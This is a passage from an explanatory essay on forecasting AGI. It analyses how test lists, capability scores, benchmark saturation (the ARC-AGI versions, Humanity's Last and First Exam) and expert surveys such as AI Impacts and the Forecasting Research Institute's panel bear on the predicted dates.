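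Real lists are somewhere in between. A better language model will tend to do better on MMLU, APPS and the Turing test together, which pushes the joint chance toward 80%. A robot that assembles a model car needs many abilities that a language model doesn't, so that test is closer to independent of the others.

A forecaster who estimates a date for each test and then gives a typical date for the whole list will therefore be too early. To have a 50% chance of passing four independent tests, AI must have an 84% chance of passing each one, and with ten tests this rises to 93%. Huang's version is even more demanding because his list could have hundreds of tests. If AI had a 99% chance of doing well on each of 100 independent tests, it would have only a 37% chance of doing well on all of them. His forecast is plausible only if success on different tests is strongly correlated, or if "do well" allows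 a few poor results.

When the tests differ in difficulty, the forecast date depends almost entirely on the hardest one. Suppose the chances of passing four tests are 99%, 98%, 97% and 40%. The chance of passing all four is about 38% if the tests are independent, and it cannot exceed 40% however they are related. Raising the first three chances to 100% would add only two percentage points. The weakly general AI question is in this position in 2026, so a better SAT score should barely change its forecast date, but a convincing run at Montezuma's Revenge should change it a great deal.

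List writers can make the requirement less strict by allowing some failures. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks and, according to the AGI Society, agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general ability. If each task has an independent 80% chance of being completed, the chance of completing all ten is 11%, but the chance of completing at least eight is 68%. Allowing failures makes the forecast less sensitive to one peculiar task, but a system could then qualify while failing at something most people would consider essential.

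### Ten abilities in place of four tests

The choice of tests on the Metaculus lists is somewhat arbitrary. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes its list from psychology instead. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They score AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth up to 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

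| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge from memory | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

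Each ability has narrower parts. Long-term memory storage, worth ten points, covers tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, summarizing the ending of yesterday's draft, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained that week. Neither model could do these tasks to any appreciable degree. Both also scored zero of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, a part of memory retrieval. People find many of these tasks simple, but GPT-5 missed nearly half of the total points, even though it earned full marks in mathematics.

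The score is capped at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that is merely good at school and early college mathematics. The score therefore measures how far a system falls short of that level, but not how far it exceeds it. It also deliberately excludes physical skills, so a system with no robot body could reach 100% and still fail Barnett's model car test.

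*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding up the scores, because strengths in one ability can then make up for weaknesses in another. An imaginary system that scored 5.7 out of 10 in every ability would get the same 57% as GPT-5, which is excellent at some things and helpless at one. The paper proposes a range of averages, from ones that let strengths compensate fully to ones that penalize every weak spot, and uses the area under the resulting curve as the score. This score shows imbalances that the ordinary average hides in the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and in the results of four other models on 17 benchmarks.

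The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, shows this effect clearly. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%. This fits the idea that a missing ability can severely limit a worker, but it hides real progress between the two models: reasoning went from zero to seven points and mathematics from four to ten. The simple total is more informative for tracking progress, but the two methods agree on whether a system has reached AGI, since only full marks on every ability give 100%.

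The most recent official result is now well out of date. The project's page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Later models may do much better on memory and vision, but GPT-5's 57% doesn't show whether they do. In September 2026, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and found that researchers had not directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions.

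*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind proposal, also lists ten mental faculties, though the set is partly different and includes attention and social cognition. According to Kahn, it suggests that a system should at least match the median person on all ten to count as AGI. Under this rule, too, the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. The researchers also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing benchmarks are weakest, so a forecaster would first have to guess what the tests for half of the list will be.

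### Lists compared with "all tasks"

Many forecasts are about work in general rather than a fixed list of tests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel requires AI to cover nearly all non-physical jobs. These definitions are closer to what people care about, because an employer wants to know whether AI can do the job, not whether it gets a perfect Winograd score.

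They are also much harder to check. When the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, though both had access to the same model. Cotra concluded that people should state clearer milestones. But in October 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade that forecast, contrasts this with the report's method for marking its past predictions, which requires every stated condition to hold.

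A fixed list of tests helps protect against enthusiasts or skeptics changing the standard after the fact. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Marcus could fairly reply that GPT-6 Astra has no published score on the earlier definition either. The dispute would be shorter if everyone had agreed on one list in advance.

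The tests on a list may not represent the wider ability they are meant to measure. All of the tasks on the two Metaculus lists are short compared with most jobs, so a system could pass them and still be unable to run a project for a month. Conversely, if AI came to do most office work in 2028 but no robot could assemble the Ferrari, Barnett's question would stay open. Experts who spoke to the Australian Computer Society for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) doubted that any one test could show whether AGI has arrived, and one thought the word "general" probably rules out such a test.

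## How long tests last before AI passes them

Huang's forecast implies that AI will pass every test on a list of existing tests by some date. A much stronger claim is that eventually nobody will be able to write a new test that people pass and AI fails.

The first claim can be true without the second ever becoming true. Suppose test writers publish a new test every three months and AI passes each one six months after it appears. AI eventually passes every test, but there are always two that it still fails. If AI needed only six weeks per test, there would be no unpassed tests for a while before each new one came out. For the second claim to be true, the writers have to run out of ideas for new tests. The second claim also covers only tests that people can pass, so it doesn't apply to open problems in mathematics.

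François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks and co-founded the ARC Prize foundation to run them, uses the stronger claim as a criterion for AGI. In December 2024 he wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Tasks that untrained people find easy suit this definition because they depend on how fast someone learns and very little on what they already know.

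This criterion is harder to game than a fixed list of tests because an AI company cannot train its models for a test that nobody has written yet. It is also harder to settle, because nobody can observe that writing such a test is impossible. If a year passes without a new one, test writers may have lost interest. A workable version might offer a large prize for any test that most adults pass and the best AI fails, and count the criterion as met if nobody wins the prize for two years. Even then, a single weakness, such as misreading clocks, could keep a system from qualifying as AGI even if it outperforms people at nearly all paid work.

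### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

The evidence on how long tests last is mostly about saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. They define saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". A benchmark is saturated when the differences between the best models are too small to distinguish from chance and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the best models score about the same but far below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may separate the scores again.

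Saturation is different from reaching human level. Models can all beat the human baseline and still have clearly different scores, or they can all stall at similar scores below it.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which indicates how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If the result is R, their index is e^(−R²), which equals 1 when the two models are level and falls toward 0 as they move apart. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95%, the index is about 0.91 if the fifth-best model scores 94%, and about 0.16 if it scores 90%.

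Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high or very high saturation. This number depends heavily on how they count questions. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, enough to make even a tiny gap between models look statistically significant. They therefore use the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If all 10,000 counted, the index in the first example would drop from 0.91 to almost zero. When they reran the analysis with full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

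Of benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats it as suggestive. The 42.9% may be more striking, since it means that many benchmarks saturate within two years. The host of an Epoch AI discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed gave an even shorter estimate, that most now saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two.

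Akhtar and colleagues also looked for choices that make a benchmark last longer. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions make small differences easier to detect. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed all but a very large effect. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not last longer than multiple-choice ones.

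ARC-AGI was one of their examples of a durable, expert-made benchmark, but it has since stopped being durable. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 20, 2026, lists ten models with the same score on the first version, 98.5%. Because the top five scores are equal, the saturation index is 1, the highest possible value.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize has released three versions of the benchmark, each after or shortly before AI caught up with the last:

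| Version | What the test-taker must do | Human result | Early AI score | Best AI score by November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer from a few examples how one colored grid turns into another | 97% and 98% for two testers | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps of reasoning | 66% for the average person | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
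| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, then win it in few moves | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, 2026) | 100% |

People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version. The two testers in the table solved every puzzle between them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AI made little progress for years. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and general language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Extending that trend would have given 10% in 2028. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with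 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public example puzzles, but the main change was that it reasoned at length before answering.

Chollet predicted at the time that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. It scored 3%, a larger drop than he expected. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cites the result as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. But by the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

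The date when AI passed ARC-AGI-2 depends on the human baseline. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore about the group. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the average person scored 66%, and five to ten people together answered every question correctly. AI overtook the average person by mid-2026. In September 2026 it reached 95%, Chollet's estimate for a smart person, but it still scores slightly below the combined group.

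ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and gets no instructions, not even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player has to experiment. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The AI score for this version also measures efficiency. For each level of a game, the foundation divides roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level by the AI's number of moves, then squares the result. If people typically need 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% for that game, however few moves it uses.

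A person who solved every game but needed 25% more moves than the baseline on every level would score only 64% by this measure. The paper therefore uses two different measures when it reports that people can solve 100% of the games and that AI systems score below 1%. The gap was still enormous in March 2026, when the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The two models that followed did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

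The scores then rose within months. GPT-5.6 got 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. The benchmark lasted about half as long as Chollet had expected. He had expected about a year, depending on how directly companies aimed at it, according to a remark quoted in a Hacker News thread.

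The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years, the second about 15 months and the third six months. Three versions from one foundation are weak evidence for a general trend, but they fit Epoch AI's impression that new tests don't last long. Running AI on the older versions also became much cheaper. By July 2026, a small DeepSeek model could score 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

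ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and come up with open-ended innovations. Regular people don't find these tasks easy, so a benchmark built on them would no longer test Chollet's criterion. EBR-bench, on which an AI system plays the same long, strategic board game repeatedly, may be a better candidate. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that AI was not bad at the game at first but had barely improved with practice, if at all. People usually get better at a board game by playing it, so a version with a measured human baseline could be the kind of test Chollet had in mind.

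### Why the set-up matters

The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from a set-up adapted to the model. On the standard set-up, even GPT-6.2 scored only 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The two set-ups differ in how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still use. A language model writes out private reasoning before each move. The standard set-up discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes the model put in its visible reply. The adapted set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning available and summarizes the record when it gets too long.

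Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that GPT-5.6 struggled to learn during a game partly because its reasoning was discarded and its old history was cut off. It added that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and lets them do so in its own products. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since Astra, ARC Prize has labeled the two kinds of result separately.

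Memory affects scores more than the amount of reasoning does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort. They range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up, but are all at least 96.7% on the adapted one. The adapted set-up is also cheaper, because the model doesn't have to work out the same things again.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Some harnesses do supply much of the skill. Early in the benchmark's development, researchers wrote one after studying a few of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness contains human ideas about particular games, and those ideas don't carry over to different ones. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games and only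 lets the model keep its own thoughts, so the model still has to work out each game.

The adapted set-up is probably the fairer of the two for comparing AI with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. On that set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is superhuman relative to the typical person who completed a level. The baseline excludes people who gave up, which makes it harder to beat. Astra cost far more than people did, at $18,817 for its 99.9% run, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the benchmark. Testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

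The choice of set-up can change which model scores higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, about nine points more than GPT-6.2. But GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7% in ARC Prize's main table, which seems to use the adapted results.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the foundation warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. By Chollet's criterion, ARC-AGI-3 is now little evidence for or against AGI, because AI has passed it and it is no longer a counterexample to a claim of AGI, but other tests may still be.

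### Questions chosen because AI got them wrong

Test writers can make a benchmark last longer by keeping only questions that current models fail. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions they released in January 2025. Experts in many academic fields submitted questions, and the organizers tested each one on several leading models. Human reviewers then considered only the questions that the models failed.

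The first published scores were below 10%, but the exam's creators thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends on the test conditions. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% with tools, on only the questions without images. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on the whole exam without tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither score is a good guide to how hard the exam is for late-2026 models.

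Low scores at the start were guaranteed, because the organizers had removed the questions that AI could answer. A score of 5% on such an exam doesn't mean that AI knows 5% of what experts know. Filtering this way also tends to increase the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Any that reviewers miss lower the highest score a model can realistically get.

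*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to easy questions. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each group began with a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

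Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When a model had to be right on every repeat of every variant in a group, those five succeeded on an average of 85.8% of groups. The drop was much larger for weaker models, which scored up to about 80 percentage points lower under this rule than when they had to be right only once. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

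The 85.8% is hard to interpret without a human score under the same rule. With four attempts at each of four variants, a model must give 16 correct answers in a row. A person who slips at random on 1% of questions would manage that about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), the same as the best models. The result also suggests that the models' mistakes are not random. A model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent, so it must be getting certain groups of variants wrong repeatedly. For someone using AI at work, this is better than random slips, provided they can find out which tasks to avoid.

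Choosing questions that models failed biases these results. The scores are probably lower than the same models would get on a random sample of easy questions, so they don't measure the error rate on simple tasks in general. The filter may also be unfair between companies, because all five models that Kelly and colleagues used to select questions came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The exam therefore targets the weak points of those companies' models and might miss those of a model from xAI or DeepSeek. The 73% for visual errors also depends partly on how many visual questions got through the filter.

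The filter has less effect when the original failures were random. A model that randomly gets 2% of attempts wrong will make at least one mistake in four attempts on about 8% of questions. All of those questions would qualify for the exam, but the model would get 98% of them right on its next attempt. Along with the progress between spring and November, this may partly explain why the best models do so well on questions chosen because they gave models trouble.

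The bias doesn't matter for Chollet's criterion. Finding some tests that people pass and AI fails is enough to show that people can still write them, and it makes sense to look where AI has failed before. How much the search finds still matters. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that a leading model would get wrong. By November, each of the top five models could solve every group of questions at least once when given several tries. The search found many easy questions, especially about pictures, that the best models sometimes get wrong, but few that they always get wrong.

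## What surveyed experts expect

The largest expert surveys are about work in general rather than particular tests. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking when machines will be able to do all work better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel similar questions.

### From three answers to one curve

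Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would have no special reason to answer. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

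A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation, and would have answered differently. This bias could be large. For example, if the 15% who answered gave a milestone a 50% chance by some year, and the other 85% would have given it 35%, the average for the whole field would be about 37%. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and found none that would change the results much. The objection applies more to the survey's questions about danger than to its dates, since someone can be unworried about AI and still expect it to reach the milestones soon.

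The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Participants ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They assume science continues without major disruption and forecast when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it.

Grace and colleagues randomly split the participants between two versions of the question. Half estimated the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years.

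To get a probability for every year, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers. For each person, a computer picks the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the chance the person gave for t₁ years ahead, and F(t₁) is the chance on the fitted curve at that time. The researchers then average all the curves year by year and publish the year when the average reaches 50%. This can be quite different from the median expert's answer.

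Suppose three experts give a milestone a 2%, 10% and 60% chance of arriving by 2035. The average is 24%, while the middle answer is 10%. If they give it a 20%, 70% and 99% chance of arriving by 2060, the average is 63% and the middle answer is 70%. The confident optimist raises the average in the early years and the confident skeptic lowers it in the late ones, so the combined curve is flatter than the middle expert's.

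Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be much worse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers to a similar question about the automation of every occupation. The mean wait for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. A few people probably answered "never", which the analysts enter as 100 million years.

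### Thirteen years earlier in one year

The combined curve from October 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so most of the change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched during those months, and the Metaculus medians moved by decades.

AI Impacts invited a wider group in 2023 than in 2022, when it covered only two conferences. The wider group probably doesn't explain the change, because where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 participants who had published at those two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

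Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. One reason may be that researchers already expected AI to do most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates could not move much earlier. When HLMI arrives depends on the hardest tasks, and opinions about those could change more.

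Some of the longer task forecasts are already out of date. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22. By 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, about two decades ahead of the theorem forecast.

### Every task or every job

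In the same survey, the forecast date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. Full automation is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between the dates for HLMI and full automation in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The gap is hard to justify because jobs are made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there should be no job left that people do better. A truck driver's work may be more than a list of separate tasks, but automating the rest of it probably wouldn't take another 69 years.

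The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also matters. These are the middle answers in Adamczewski's table of raw responses:

| Milestone | Participants who named the years | Participants who named the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% chance in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

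Forecasts differed between two versions of the question, one asking participants for a number of years and the other for a probability. The wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years in one version and 40 in the other. Grace and colleagues' averaged curves also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years. For occupations, the median participant who gave years expected a 50% chance after 70 years, while the median participant who gave probabilities expected only a 10% chance after 50 years. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

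Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts. Mentioning 40 or 50 years in a question may lead people to spread their probability over more distant dates, while mentioning a 90% chance may lead them to think near-certainty is normal. Grace and colleagues reasonably give the two versions equal weight, so 2047 is a compromise between an earlier date and a later one.

The paper also offers some possible reasons for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the HLMI question, which was about tasks, told people to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before the occupations question, participants had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have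 pictured robots when they thought of jobs but not when they thought of tasks, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the work. But the jobs that people expected to last longest were most often in computing and mathematics, so doubts about robots explain at most part of the gap.

The participants may not have realized how much their views differed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

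### One survey, three headline dates

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how far the results depend on the analysts' choices. One choice was to fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of the points exactly but usually misses the third, sometimes by a lot. One participant gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. But using more flexible curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

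Two other choices had large effects. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, reasoning that the two questions were nearly the same, and used the median probability for each year instead of the average.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
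| Tasks and occupations merged, middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The merged analysis gives an earlier 80% date than either original analysis. Merging alone couldn't cause this. The date is earlier because the merged analysis uses the median probability, which ignores how extreme the skeptics are. When more than half of the participants are almost certain that a milestone will have arrived, the median is close to 100%, however low the other participants' probabilities are. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it mainly for convenience.

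Merging the two questions is easier to defend, though neither wording produced the merged date of 2073. That date depends on giving the questions equal weight, and a reader who thinks the occupations question misled people could reasonably give it less. Merging mainly helps by stopping people from picking the date they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for HLMI, and one gave both.

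The range of opinion may be the most informative part of the reanalysis. The middle half of participants put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Published charts of the survey usually have a narrow band around the curve, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average. The band shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

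AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and has since published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title also describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". As in earlier rounds, the participants had published at top AI venues. The shift toward earlier dates suggests that 2047 was already too late to represent researchers' opinion by the end of 2024. The participants also answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI and similar tests.

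### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source for recent opinion. AI Impacts draws a new set of people for each survey, but LEAP surveys the same panel every month, in rounds called waves. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to map the full range of views among experts and the general public, including their reasons.

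Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) received answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It compares them with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, so the median expert here probably knows less about how AI systems work than the median author at an AI conference, and more about how companies and governments adopt them.

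The panel gave its AGI forecasts in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. They use the strict definition given earlier, which sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job. The main text of the institute's post gives this standard, but a footnote describes a higher one, beating "the top human performance" on most such work.

| Question in Wave 8 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
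|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

If AGI arrives this century, the experts think there is a 25% chance it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance it comes by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, these fall to roughly 20% and 60%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

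The software forecasts are about time horizons, which the evaluation organization METR measures by comparing AI systems with the time human experts need for the same tasks. The experts expect AI to handle a full day's programming in 2030 and AGI to take another twenty years. These views are compatible because the AGI definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those where the work is hard to check or much of the job is dealing with people, so a single occupation that AI can't do is enough to delay it. But the near-term dates are also the ones that recent progress most calls into question. Anthropic's Mythos preview model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, already close to the panel's forecasts for the end of the year.

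LEAP can also show whether individuals change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, the panel forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

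In 2026 the panel put AGI at 2050, three years later than the date the AI Impacts researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This is puzzling because HLMI is harder to reach, so AGI should come first. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task, while the panel allows AGI to cost five times as much as people. The panel also made its forecast after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

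Part of the explanation may be that the panel's economists and policy researchers expect slower progress than people who build AI. HLMI also only has to be feasible, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale, which could take some years longer. The wording of the questions may matter just as much. Adamczewski's merged date of 2073 for the 2023 survey would put the milestones in a sensible order. The similarity of 2047 and 2050 is not evidence that two independent groups have found the right answer.

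The panel's May 2026 dates for AGI seem to be its most recent, because the next two waves had other subjects. Wave 9, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and Wave 10 was about health, wealth and happiness.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

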